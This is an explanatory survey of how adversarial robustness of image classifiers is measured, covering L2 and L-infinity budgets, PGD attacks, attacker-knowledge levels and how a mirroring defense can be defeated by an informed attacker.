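# Evaluating image-classifier robustness: what the attacker knows, and how far each image may be changed in L2 or L-infinity distance

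## What a robust-accuracy figure measures

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Classifiers that do very well on ordinary photographs often mislabel a picture once someone has changed its pixels by amounts a person would not notice. Such a picture is called an adversarial image. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), shows a photograph of a pig that the network labels an airliner after faint noise is added. Random noise seldom has this effect, so the attacker has to compute the noise, usually from the network itself.

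A defense is any change to the classifier, its training or its input that is meant to prevent these errors. Researchers usually grade a defense by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has altered each one within a fixed limit. Clean accuracy is the share it labels correctly when no attacker has altered the images.

Most published figures come from three image datasets. MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck, with 10,000 images for testing. ImageNet has 1.2 million training images and 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes, according to *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017).

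### Images as vectors, and the size of a change

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a grey-scale image of h by w pixels as a vector with hw entries and a colour image as a vector with 3hw entries, each from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). An MNIST digit therefore has 784 entries and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 at 224 by 224 pixels, the input size used in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

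The network turns this vector into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities, and the predicted label is the class with the largest number. If the logits for cat, dog and truck are 2, 1 and −1, softmax gives about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, and the label is "cat". If an attacker changes the first two logits to 1.4 and 1.6, the label becomes "dog", regardless of how small the margin is.

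The difference between the altered image and the original is the perturbation, written δ. It has one entry for every entry of the image, and its size depends on the choice of norm. Take an image with only three entries and the perturbation (0.03, −0.04, 0):

- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.03² + 0.04² + 0²) = 0.05.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any entry, here 0.04.

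If an attacker changes one of an image's three entries by 0.04, the change has an L2 norm and an L-infinity norm of 0.04. Changing all three entries by 0.04 leaves the L-infinity norm at 0.04 but raises the L2 norm to about 0.069. The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), is the largest norm the attacker's change may have.

Many small changes to an image can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. The lecture notes show this for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the image's entries. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, the attacker raises each entry with a positive weight by ε and lowers each entry with a negative weight by ε, which raises the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. On a CIFAR-10 image with the common budget of ε = 8/255, this has the same effect as changing about 96 entries with weights of average size from 0 to 1. Neural networks are not linear,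 but the most common kind is piecewise linear, and one hypothesis is that adversarial images arise because small changes add up in the same way.

### A worst case that nobody can compute

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines robust accuracy as the fraction of test images for which no successful perturbation exists within the budget. For n test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, and a classifier C, that is

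robust accuracy(ε) = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [C(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong, and δ ranges over the perturbations that keep every entry of the image between 0 and 1. Because of the minimum, an image counts as an error if even one allowed perturbation makes the classifier mislabel it. The zero perturbation is allowed, so images that the classifier mislabels unperturbed also count as errors, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

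The formula is an average of worst cases, which hides differences between images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size, a classifier could score 90% and fail on every picture of a ship.

In principle, one could find the minimum by trying every permitted version of an image. Stored images have 256 brightness levels, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255 leaves up to 17 possible values for each entry. But a CIFAR-10 image then has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats this difficulty as central to the subject, because a few hundred random samples will estimate an average well, but no such shortcut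 exists for a worst case.

Evaluators run an attack, which searches a tiny fraction of the allowed perturbations. If the attack finds one that causes a wrong label, the image is not robust. If it finds none, the evaluator counts the image as robust, although an untried perturbation may still succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

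In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) defined a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between the model's true worst-case loss and the loss that the attack achieves. A good score can come from robustness or from obscurity, and the two can't be distinguished from the score alone. They then attacked several published defenses with a method that needs no gradients and instead compares the model's outputs at pairs of nearby images to infer how to change the image. Accuracy fell from 75% to 0% for a denoising defense for ImageNet, and from 75% to under 10% for PixelDefend, which cleans up CIFAR-10 images before classification. For a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images, the same method did not reduce accuracy below the 47% found in the original test.

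Running only one attack can still greatly overstate a classifier's robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tests a face classifier trained with MID, a method meant to protect the privacy of training data. The test used 1,024 images, a budget of 0.031 and AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Accuracy was 88.8% under Square, a gradient-free attack in the set, but 0.9% under one that follows gradients. The about nine images that withstood the gradient attack each fell to at least one of the others, so accuracy was 0% when an image had to survive all four attacks to count as robust.

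Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, uses an analogy to explain why surviving a fixed attack proves so little. A cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places can be broken by shifting the letters back by 13. Changing the shift to 14 defeats that attack but makes the cipher no more secure.

True robust accuracy also has a lower bound, called certified accuracy. This is the share of images for which a program called a verifier can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that accuracy under attack can never be lower than certified accuracy. True robust accuracy lies between the two, but most tables report only the upper bound, accuracy under attack. Proofs are much harder to get than attacks, and in 2019 Carlini and colleagues found that the best defenses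 without proofs often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude beyond what anyone could certify.

### Projected gradient descent

Many published robust-accuracy figures come from an attack called projected gradient descent, or PGD. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued that PGD is about as strong as an attack using only gradients can be. As evidence, they reported that 100,000 runs from different random starting points on the same image ended at very similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. This supports their conjecture for the networks they studied, but it doesn't show that PGD is a strong attack when a defense makes the gradients useless, a problem known as gradient masking.

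PGD changes an image to increase the network's loss, usually the cross-entropy loss. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so it grows as that probability falls. The gradient g of the loss with respect to the image has one entry for each entry of the image, equal to the rate at which the loss changes as that image entry increases. The network's parameters stay fixed during the attack, whereas training uses gradients to change them and keeps the images fixed.

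Each round of the attack takes a step of size α from the current altered image z, in the direction that raises the loss fastest for a step of that size. The direction depends on the norm. With an L-infinity limit on the step, the best move changes every entry by the full α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. With an L2 limit the best move follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α. After the step, the perturbation may exceed the budget, and a projection returns it to the allowed region around the original image x:

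L-infinity: z ← clip(z + α · sign(g), from x − ε to x + ε)

L2: d = z + α · g/‖g‖₂ − x, then z ← x + d · min(1, ε/‖d‖₂)

For an L-infinity budget, the attack clips each entry of the perturbation that exceeds the budget. For an L2 budget, it scales down the whole perturbation by one factor if its L2 length exceeds the budget. Both versions end each round by clipping every entry of the image to valid pixel values, from 0 to 1. This last clip can only move an entry back toward its original value, so the perturbation stays within the budget.

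A three-entry image is enough to follow one round by hand. The original is (0.50, 0.99, 0.20), the attack starts from the perturbation (0.02, 0, −0.01), and the gradient at that point is (2, 1, −2), which has length 3. The steps are larger than an evaluator would choose, so that the projections change the result.

| | L-infinity, ε = 0.03, α = 0.02 | L2, ε = 0.05, α = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Step | (0.02, 0.02, −0.02) | (0.04, 0.02, −0.04) |
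| Perturbation after the step | (0.04, 0.02, −0.03) | (0.06, 0.02, −0.05) |
| Perturbation after projection | (0.03, 0.02, −0.03) | (0.037, 0.012, −0.031) |
| Image after the clip to 0–1 | (0.53, 1.00, 0.17) | (0.537, 1.000, 0.169) |

In the L-infinity column, only the first entry had exceeded 0.03, so only that entry was clipped back to the limit. In the L2 column, the perturbation had length 0.081, so all three entries were multiplied by 0.05/0.081, or about 0.62. The middle pixel was then capped at 1 in both cases. The next round computes the gradient at the new image and repeats these steps.

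The starting perturbation in the example represents a random start. For L-infinity, an evaluator typically draws each entry at random between −ε and ε. For L2, the attack library torchattacks draws a random direction and then a random length of at most ε. A random start helps when the gradient at the original image points the wrong way, and using several starts gives the search more chances per image. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 93.2% with one start and 90.4% with twenty. With 100 steps and twenty starts, accuracy was 89.3%.

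The number of steps matters just as much. Under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step predecessor of PGD, the CIFAR-10 network in the same paper had an accuracy of 56.1%. Seven steps of PGD lowered this to 50.0%, and twenty steps to 45.8%. The network, norm and budget were the same throughout, so the drop of about ten points is due only to a more thorough search. Some of the drop occurs because seven steps are too few to cross the allowed region. The budget was 8/255 and each step 2/255, so an entry can move at most 14/255 in seven steps, while the region is 16/255 wide.

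The attacks described so far are untargeted, so they succeed with any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns a wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. It takes only a small change in code to compute the loss for that label and reduce it. Robust accuracy counts any wrong label as an error, so an untargeted attack is the natural choice. Hitting a single fixed target is harder, so testing only that would make the defense look better. Carlini and colleagues still advise trying both. Lowering the network's confidence in the right answer and raising its confidence in a wrong one are different searches, and targeting each wrong label in turn sometimes finds images that a single untargeted run misses.

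### Adversarial training

PGD is also the basis of the best-known defense, adversarial training. Each round of training takes a batch of images, alters them with an attack that maximises the loss under the network's current parameters, and then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network this way against seven-step PGD. They also found that training against a weak attack may not protect against a stronger one. At larger budgets, networks trained on FGSM images learned to classify those images correctly but had no robustness to PGD. Adversarial training also reduces clean accuracy, which was 87.3% for their network against 95.2% with ordinary training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compiled the results for 98 defended CIFAR-10 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench, all at an L-infinity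 budget of 8/255. Their mean clean accuracy was 87.49% and their mean robust accuracy 53.44%. The most robust model reached 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. On average, the models' clean accuracy was 7.59 points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

### Reading one row of a table

Here is a row for an invented defense, with more detail than many papers put in one place.

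| Defense | Data | Attacker | Norm | Budget | Attack | Images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | CIFAR-10 | perfect-knowledge | L-infinity | 8/255 | untargeted PGD, 100 steps of 2/255, 10 random starts | 1,000 | 88.0% | 51.0% |

Of the 1,000 images, the classifier mislabelled 120 before any attack. The attack changed the label of another 370, and the remaining 510 were still labelled correctly after all ten starts, giving a robust accuracy of 51.0%. Some papers leave out the images that were mislabelled before the attack, so they would report the same result as 510 out of 880, or 58.0%. If one paper reports this result as 58% and another as 51%, they differ only in which images they count.

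A "perfect-knowledge" attacker knows the defense, including its code and trained parameters, and designs the attack against it. The same 51% would be much weaker evidence of robustness if it were measured against a limited-knowledge attacker, who lacks the trained parameters, and weaker still against a zero-knowledge attacker, who does not know that a defense exists.

The norm and budget define the region the attack searches, and the 51% applies only to that region. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) treats such a figure as one point on a curve that shows accuracy at every budget. The number used for the budget also depends on the brightness scale. Mądry and colleagues write the budget as 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1.

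A robust-accuracy figure is an upper bound. Readers can judge how tight it is only if they know how hard the evaluator searched for adversarial examples, so the table includes an attack column. The name "PGD" alone is not enough detail. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, tests with both 20 and 100 steps and gives the step size, ε/10.

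Sampling error depends on the number of images tested. A robust accuracy of 51% on 1,000 randomly chosen images has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. On the full 10,000 test images, the margin is about 1 point. If another defense scored 53% on a different 1,000 images, the scores would not show which defense is better.

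## Stating what the attacker knows

The same defense can score above 70% against one attacker and close to zero against another who knows one more fact, so an evaluator has to settle the attacker's knowledge before running any attack. The zero-, limited- and perfect-knowledge attackers come from Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). They tested ten detectors, which are defenses that try to recognise adversarial images and reject them. In their setting a classifier F assigns the labels, a detector D screens the images, and the attackers differ in what they know about D:

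- The zero-knowledge attacker computes adversarial images against F and does not know that D is in place.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows which detection scheme protects F and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
- The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the scheme and D's trained parameters, and tries to fool F and D at the same time.

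For a defense that is not a detector, D stands for whatever the defender has added to the classifier.

The name "zero-knowledge" is misleading because this attacker has the whole undefended model, including its weights, and can compute exact gradients through it. The attacker only doesn't know that there is a defense. Researchers call an attack "white-box" if the attacker can see the model's parameters and "black-box" if not, so a zero-knowledge attack is a white-box attack on the undefended model. The evaluator then tests the resulting images on the defended model.

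That makes the word "white-box" ambiguous in a results table. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) presents a defense for CLIP, a model that labels a picture by comparing it with written class names. It tests the defense against an attacker who has the model's weights, the class names and the text templates around them. The attacker is "oblivious to the test-time defense" and computes the perturbation before the defense acts. The paper calls this white-box access to the undefended model and describes it as the established setting for defenses of its kind. A reader who saw only "white-box" could easily mistake the results for perfect-knowledge ones.

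Each attacker calls for a different test. For zero knowledge, the evaluator attacks the classifier F and feeds the resulting images to the defended system. For perfect knowledge, the evaluator writes a new loss function that covers both the classifier and the defense, which Carlini and Wagner consider the hardest step. For limited knowledge, the evaluator trains a substitute for the defended model in the same way, but on separate data of similar size and quality. The evaluator then attacks the substitute with full access and tries the resulting images on the defended model. This attack relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial image made against one model to fool another.

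Some defenses have no separate part D to withhold from the attacker. If one network both labels and detects, Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker has no access to its parameters. They then compare the attack with a black-box attack on an undefended classifier, so that the defense gets no credit for the attacker's lack of access. Adversarial training raises a similar problem because it changes the classifier's own weights, so the nearest thing to an undefended model is a network with the same architecture trained only on unaltered images.

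### Where the terms come from, and what else they mean

Carlini and Wagner credit their scheme to *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013), but that paper describes only two attackers, one with perfect knowledge and one with limited knowledge. Carlini and Wagner added the zero-knowledge attacker.

The limited-knowledge attacker also changed between the two papers. Biggio and colleagues studied programs that sort PDF files into harmless and malicious ones. Their attackers differ in what they know about the classifier itself, because there was no separate defense. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of classifier and which properties of a file it uses, but has neither the trained classifier nor its training data. This attacker collects similar files, has the target label them, and trains a substitute on those labels. In the experiments,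 100 such files, a fifth as many as in the target's training set, were enough for attacks that succeeded almost as often as those with perfect knowledge. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker starts from a much better position, usually having the classifier and lacking only the detector.

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) use "zero-knowledge" for yet another attacker, a black-box one who cannot see the model and can only send it inputs and read the labels or confidence scores. They define complete knowledge as knowing the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Their zero-knowledge attacker has at best an estimate of each. They doubt that an attacker's knowledge is ever zero. Anyone attacking an image classifier for animals, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals.

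Both meanings are in use. *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) uses the black-box meaning. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a paper on detecting adversarial images, uses "Limited Knowledge" for an attacker who has the full classifier but is unaware of the detector, although this is exactly Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker.

"Zero knowledge" can also describe the defender. Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019), in *ZK-GanDef*, call a training method "zero knowledge" if it uses no adversarial images, and "full knowledge" if it does. Their method trains the classifier on images with random noise, while a second network is trained to predict from the classifier's logits whether an image was noisy. On MNIST, training took 92% less time than adversarial training with PGD. They defend against white-box attacks, so "zero knowledge" in their title doesn't describe what the attacker knows.

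Besides the label, a reader needs to know whether the attacker had the undefended model's weights and whether the attacker knew of the defense.

### Why extra knowledge cannot raise robust accuracy

Take one defense, one set of test images, one norm and one budget. The perfect-knowledge attacker also has the undefended model, and is free to ignore the defense and run any attack that the zero-knowledge attacker could run. The best perfect-knowledge attack is therefore at least as successful as the best zero-knowledge one. The same reasoning applies to a limited-knowledge attacker who has the undefended model. Writing R for the defended classifier's robust accuracy against the best attack open to each attacker,

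R(perfect) ≤ R(limited) ≤ R(zero) ≤ clean accuracy

A supposedly stronger attacker is guaranteed to do at least as much damage as a weaker one only if it has everything the weaker one has. The limited-knowledge attacker of Biggio and colleagues lacks the classifier's weights, while Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker has them. Neither can imitate the other, so either could do more damage.

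Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of what attackers know in published work, turn the ordering into a theorem. They represent each kind of information as an oracle, a device that the attacker can question. One oracle dominates another if an efficient program can always work out the second one's answers from those of the first. For information about a defense they distinguish three levels:

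1. Full awareness gives the attacker the defense's algorithm and its true parameters.
2. Partial awareness gives the algorithm and a set of candidate parameters, one of which is the true one.
3. At the lowest level, the attacker has only a set of defenses that might be in use.

Each level is strictly stronger than the next. An attacker with full awareness has everything that partial awareness offers, because the true parameters are in the candidate set. To match full awareness, an attacker with partial awareness would need a program that always picks the true parameters from that set, which means guessing a random choice correctly every time. Full awareness corresponds to perfect knowledge and partial awareness to limited knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker knows nothing about the defense and ranks below all three levels.

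Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 papers on attacks, most of them recent, and none of the attacks used information about a defense. An evaluator who runs the newest published attack on the undefended model is therefore doing a zero-knowledge test, however strong the attack is.

The theorem ranks information, but a real attacker may use that information poorly. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, 600 survive a zero-knowledge attack and 640 survive an attack designed with full knowledge of the defense. The second attack must be flawed, because its designer could have reached 600 by reusing the first. If 550 images survive both attacks, the perfect-knowledge figure to report is 55.0%, since an attacker can test both versions of each image on a copy of the defense and submit whichever works.

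The ordering also helps an evaluator decide when to run the limited-knowledge test. Carlini and Wagner consider it interesting only if the zero-knowledge attack fails and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeds. If the zero-knowledge attack breaks the defense, an attacker with limited knowledge can use the same images. If the perfect-knowledge attack fails, an attacker who knows less will fail too. In the remaining case, the test measures how much protection the defender gets from keeping the trained parameters private.

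Skipping the transfer test when the perfect-knowledge attack fails is risky, because the attack may have failed due to gradient masking. Images computed on a substitute do not depend on the defended model's gradients. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend trying transfer on any defense, using a substitute as similar to the defended model as possible, and they suggest the undefended version as one source of images. If the transferred images succeed where the perfect-knowledge attack failed, that attack was flawed.

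### A defense that mirrors each image

How well a defense performs can depend heavily on whether the attacker knows a single fact. The very simple defense in *Symmetry Defense Against CNN Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Lindqvist, 2022) flips each image left to right and then classifies it with an ordinary, undefended network. Lindqvist tested it on ImageNet against 100-step PGD aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label. The attacker knew the network and its parameters but not that the defender would flip the image. The values in the last column are derived, as explained below, and were not measured by Lindqvist.

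| Budget | Undefended | Mirrored, zero-knowledge attack | Mirrored, perfect-knowledge attack (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.26% | 77.15% | 77.15% |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 0.00% | 74.27% | about 0% |
| L2, 3.0 | 0.03% | 73.74% | about 0% |

Flipping each image horizontally before classifying it barely reduces clean accuracy, because the network was trained on randomly mirrored photographs and recognises a dog facing either way. But the network does not treat the two orientations identically, so a perturbation that PGD has fitted to one loses most of its effect when the image is flipped, and the network usually predicts the correct label again. If the network gave every image and its mirror image the same label, flipping would offer no protection.

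An attacker who knows about the flip needs two extra steps. Write M for mirroring, f for the undefended network and x for the original image, with correct label y. The defended classifier returns f(Mx). The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Mirror the original, which gives Mx.
2. Run PGD on the undefended network from Mx, with the usual budget ε. If it succeeds, it finds a perturbation η, of norm at most ε, for which f(Mx + η) is a wrong label.
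3. Mirror the result back and submit x′ = M(Mx + η).

The defense now mirrors x′. Since mirroring twice restores an image, the network receives Mx + η, the image the attacker prepared, and returns the wrong label.

The submitted image also stays within the budget. Since M(Mx + η) = x + Mη, the perturbation of the original image is Mη. Mirroring only reorders the entries of η, which changes neither the sum of their squares nor their largest absolute value, so Mη has the same L2 and L-infinity norms as η. The image's entries also remain between 0 and 1.

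For example, suppose x is a single row of three pixels, (0.20, 0.50, 0.90). Its mirror image Mx is (0.90, 0.50, 0.20). If PGD finds the perturbation η = (−0.010, 0.010, 0.015), the attacked mirror image is (0.890, 0.510, 0.215). The attacker flips it back and submits (0.215, 0.510, 0.890), which differs from x by (0.015, 0.010, −0.010). In either orientation, the perturbation has an L-infinity norm of 0.015, just inside a budget of 4/255, and an L2 norm of about 0.021.

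Every allowed perturbation of Mx corresponds in this way to exactly one allowed perturbation of x. So the defended classifier's robust accuracy on the test images equals the undefended network's on the mirrored test images, at every budget and in both norms. Without an attack, the undefended network's accuracy is 77.26% on the originals and 77.15% on the mirrored images. PGD at 4/255 reduced its accuracy on the originals to 0.00%, and there is no reason to expect it to do noticeably better on the mirrored ones under the same attack.

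The evaluator can bring the 74.27% down without programming the two extra steps, by running PGD on the complete defended classifier, flip included. The gradient with respect to x is then the mirrored gradient of the network at Mx, so each step of the attack is the mirror image of the step described above.

Lindqvist accepts that an informed attacker can defeat a single flip by flipping the finished adversarial image, and proposes a defense that uses four versions of each image against such an attacker. Flipping only the finished image would fool the network, but the submitted image would be mirrored relative to the original and, for most photographs, far outside the distance budget. To stay within the budget, the attacker has to flip the image before the attack as well as after it.

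This defense has no trained parameters of its own, so a limited-knowledge attacker who has the network and knows about the flip has perfect knowledge. A variant in the same paper replaces every entry p of the image with 1 − p, as in a photographic negative, and classifies the result with a second network trained on negatives. Its accuracy was 74.54% at 4/255 against an attack on the ordinary network. An attacker with perfect knowledge can attack the second network on the negative and then invert the result, which reverses the sign of every change and leaves both norms unchanged. A limited-knowledge test of this variant would give new information, because the attacker would first have to train another network on negatives and hope that the resulting images also fool the second network.

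### What the defender may keep secret

Kerckhoffs' principle, which security engineers take from a work of 1883, holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. By this principle, a defender should not rely on keeping the flip secret. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to image classifiers, including those whose parameters the attacker cannot see. They allow a defender to hold back a small amount of information, like the key of a cipher, if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract any of it by querying the system.

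The flip fails the second condition. An attacker who suspects a flip can take an adversarial image made for the undefended network, mirror it and submit it. If the system returns the same wrong label the network gave, it is probably flipping its inputs.

The defender may keep random numbers secret if they are drawn afresh for every image and the attacker knows their distribution. For example, a perfect-knowledge attacker may know that a defense shifts each image at random by up to four pixels, but not which shift the next image will get. The defender should not count as secret a random vector that is drawn once and added to every output, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from an observed one.

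Trained weights fall in between. Companies keep them private, but replacing them requires retraining, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum point out that attackers can approximate a model from its outputs. A limited-knowledge result therefore describes protection that may weaken as an attacker collects outputs.

### Reporting the weaker attacker as well

Carlini and colleagues see "no justification" for studying the zero-knowledge attacker, who is unaware of the defense. They consider resisting this attacker a bare minimum that gives no sign the defense will survive a stronger one. In an earlier paper, Carlini and Wagner used this attacker only to show that some detectors failed even then. They now regret not making that explicit and ask others not to cite the paper in support of such tests.

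Earlier experience with malware supports them. Biggio and Roli recount that Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files in 2013, and the most aggressive evasion they could devise worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. Šrndić and Laskov attributed this to the detector's complex nonlinear mathematics, but their evasion method was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio and Roli's group then evaded nonlinear classifiers by following their gradients, and Šrndić and Laskov later used that attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too.

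The usual argument for testing against weaker attackers is that they are more realistic. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems, because their owners guard the parameters closely. This is a good reason to test against black-box attackers but a poor reason to test against the zero-knowledge attacker, who has all of the undefended model's weights. That attacker is realistic in a narrower case, where a company puts an undisclosed filter in front of a model that anyone can download.

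A better reason is that the two figures together are more informative than either alone. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, accepts that attackers will rarely know a system's trained parameters. It still tests against an attacker with perfect knowledge, because the result bounds how bad things can get and gives a reference point for weaker attackers. For the mirroring defense, the gap between the two figures at 4/255 is about 74 percentage points, so nearly all of its measured robustness depends on the attacker not knowing about the flip. A defense that scored 55% against one attacker and 50% against the other would depend much less on secrecy.

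The zero-knowledge figure can also be compared with those in earlier papers that report only that setting, which is why *ReACT-CLIP* uses it. The test also takes little work, and if a defense fails it, there is no need to design a custom attack.

None of these reasons makes the zero-knowledge figure a measure of worst-case robustness, so the perfect-knowledge figure should come first, with the zero-knowledge figure beside it for the same norm, budget and images. Since papers use these terms differently, the caption should also say what the attacker knows, for example, "The attacker has the network's weights but does not know that the defense mirrors the image."

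## Choosing the norm and the budget

After settling what the attacker knows, an evaluator has to set a budget, the limit on how far the attacker may change each image. Carlini and colleagues explain that budgets are usually small because people assume a small change leaves the image's true class the same, so a classifier that changes its answer has made an error. They ask anyone who sets a budget to justify it. In practice, evaluators mostly copy their budgets from a few earlier works that contain little justification for the numbers.

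### Where the usual budgets come from

Mądry and colleagues used an L-infinity budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and both budgets are still the usual choices. They wanted the allowed changes to capture "perceptual similarity" and adopted the L-infinity norm because earlier work had treated it as natural. They did not derive either number, and left better notions of similarity to future research.

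The usual ImageNet budgets and the L2 budget for CIFAR-10 appear in *robustness*, a software library from Mądry's laboratory (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). The library includes networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 at L2 budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and on ImageNet at budgets of L2 3.0, L-infinity 4/255 and L-infinity 8/255. Its description gives no reason for any of these values.

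*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the public leaderboard, set the budget for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, and for ImageNet at 4/255 in L-infinity. It relied on "thresholds established in the literature", which are supposed to be small enough that no image's true label changes, but it cites no measurement that confirms this. The CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255 is the most commonly reported part of the leaderboard, according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021).

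The paper has no ImageNet ranking for L2, so authors such as Lindqvist take the 3.0 from the library. MNIST has no usual L2 budget. Mądry and colleagues tested their network up to 4.5 and noted that the altered digits could confuse even people.

| Dataset | Norm | Usual budget | Who set it | Reason given for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L-infinity | 0.3 | Mądry and colleagues | None |
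| MNIST | L2 | None; tested up to 4.5 | Mądry and colleagues | None |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, then Croce and colleagues | Established use; label should not change |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 | MadryLab, then Croce and colleagues | Established use; label should not change |
| ImageNet | L-infinity | 4/255 | MadryLab, then Croce and colleagues | Established use; label should not change |
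| ImageNet | L2 | 3.0 | MadryLab | None |

All of these numbers are conventions. None of these papers derives a budget from a measurement of what people notice or where labels change, and none explains why the L-infinity budget for ImageNet is half the one for CIFAR-10. The main reason to use these values is that other people's results are available at the same ones.

### Converting between the norms

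For any perturbation δ with d entries,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

If an image has d entries, the L2 norm of a change is at least as large as its L-infinity norm and at most √d times as large. This is because the sum of the squared changes is at least the square of the largest change and at most d times that square. The two norms are equal if the attacker changes a single entry, and the L2 norm reaches its upper limit if the attacker changes every entry by the same amount.

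| | d | √d | L2 length if every entry changes by the L-infinity budget | Change per entry if the L2 budget is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 0.3 gives 8.40 | 4.5 gives 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 8/255 gives 1.74 | 0.5 gives 2.3/255 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 388 | 4/255 gives 6.09 | 3.0 gives 2.0/255 |

Neither region in a pair contains the other, although the table makes the L2 budgets look stricter. On CIFAR-10, changing every entry by 8/255 produces an L2 distance three and a half times the L2 budget of 0.5. But an attacker with that L2 budget can change one entry by 0.5, almost sixteen times the L-infinity budget. Both changes are possible on any image, because an entry between 0 and 1 can always move by at least 0.5 either up or down. On ImageNet, changing every entry by 4/255 produces an L2 distance about twice the L2 budget of 3.0, while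 an attacker with that L2 budget can change all three colours of twelve pixels by 0.5 each.

An L2 region contains the L-infinity region of budget ε only if the L2 budget is at least √d · ε, and fits inside it only if the L2 budget is at most ε. For ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, neither region contains the other when the L2 budget is between 0.031 and 1.74.

An attacker with an L2 budget has to choose how to distribute it across the image. A budget of 0.5 allows a change of 8/255 in at most 254 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 entries, about one in twelve. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows that change in every entry. A random perturbation within this L-infinity budget has an L2 length of about 1.0, so PGD with a random start usually begins at about twice the L2 budget.

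If one defense is scored at L-infinity 8/255 and another at L2 0.5, the scores can't be used to tell which is more robust. To test a published claim, an evaluator should use the norm and budget in the claim. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense claimed to be robust up to an L2 distance of 1.5. Finding adversarial images within an L-infinity distance of 0.1 would be useful but would not refute the claim, because on CIFAR-10 the changes to those images could have an L2 norm of 5.5.

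### What each norm lets the attacker draw

Under an L-infinity limit, an attacker gains most by changing nearly every pixel value a little, which covers the picture in faint noise. An L2 limit lets the attacker leave much of the picture almost untouched and make stronger changes where the classifier is most sensitive. In practice, the results can look alike. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) describes square noise patterns on ballot images under both norms, and these patterns become more prominent as the budget grows.

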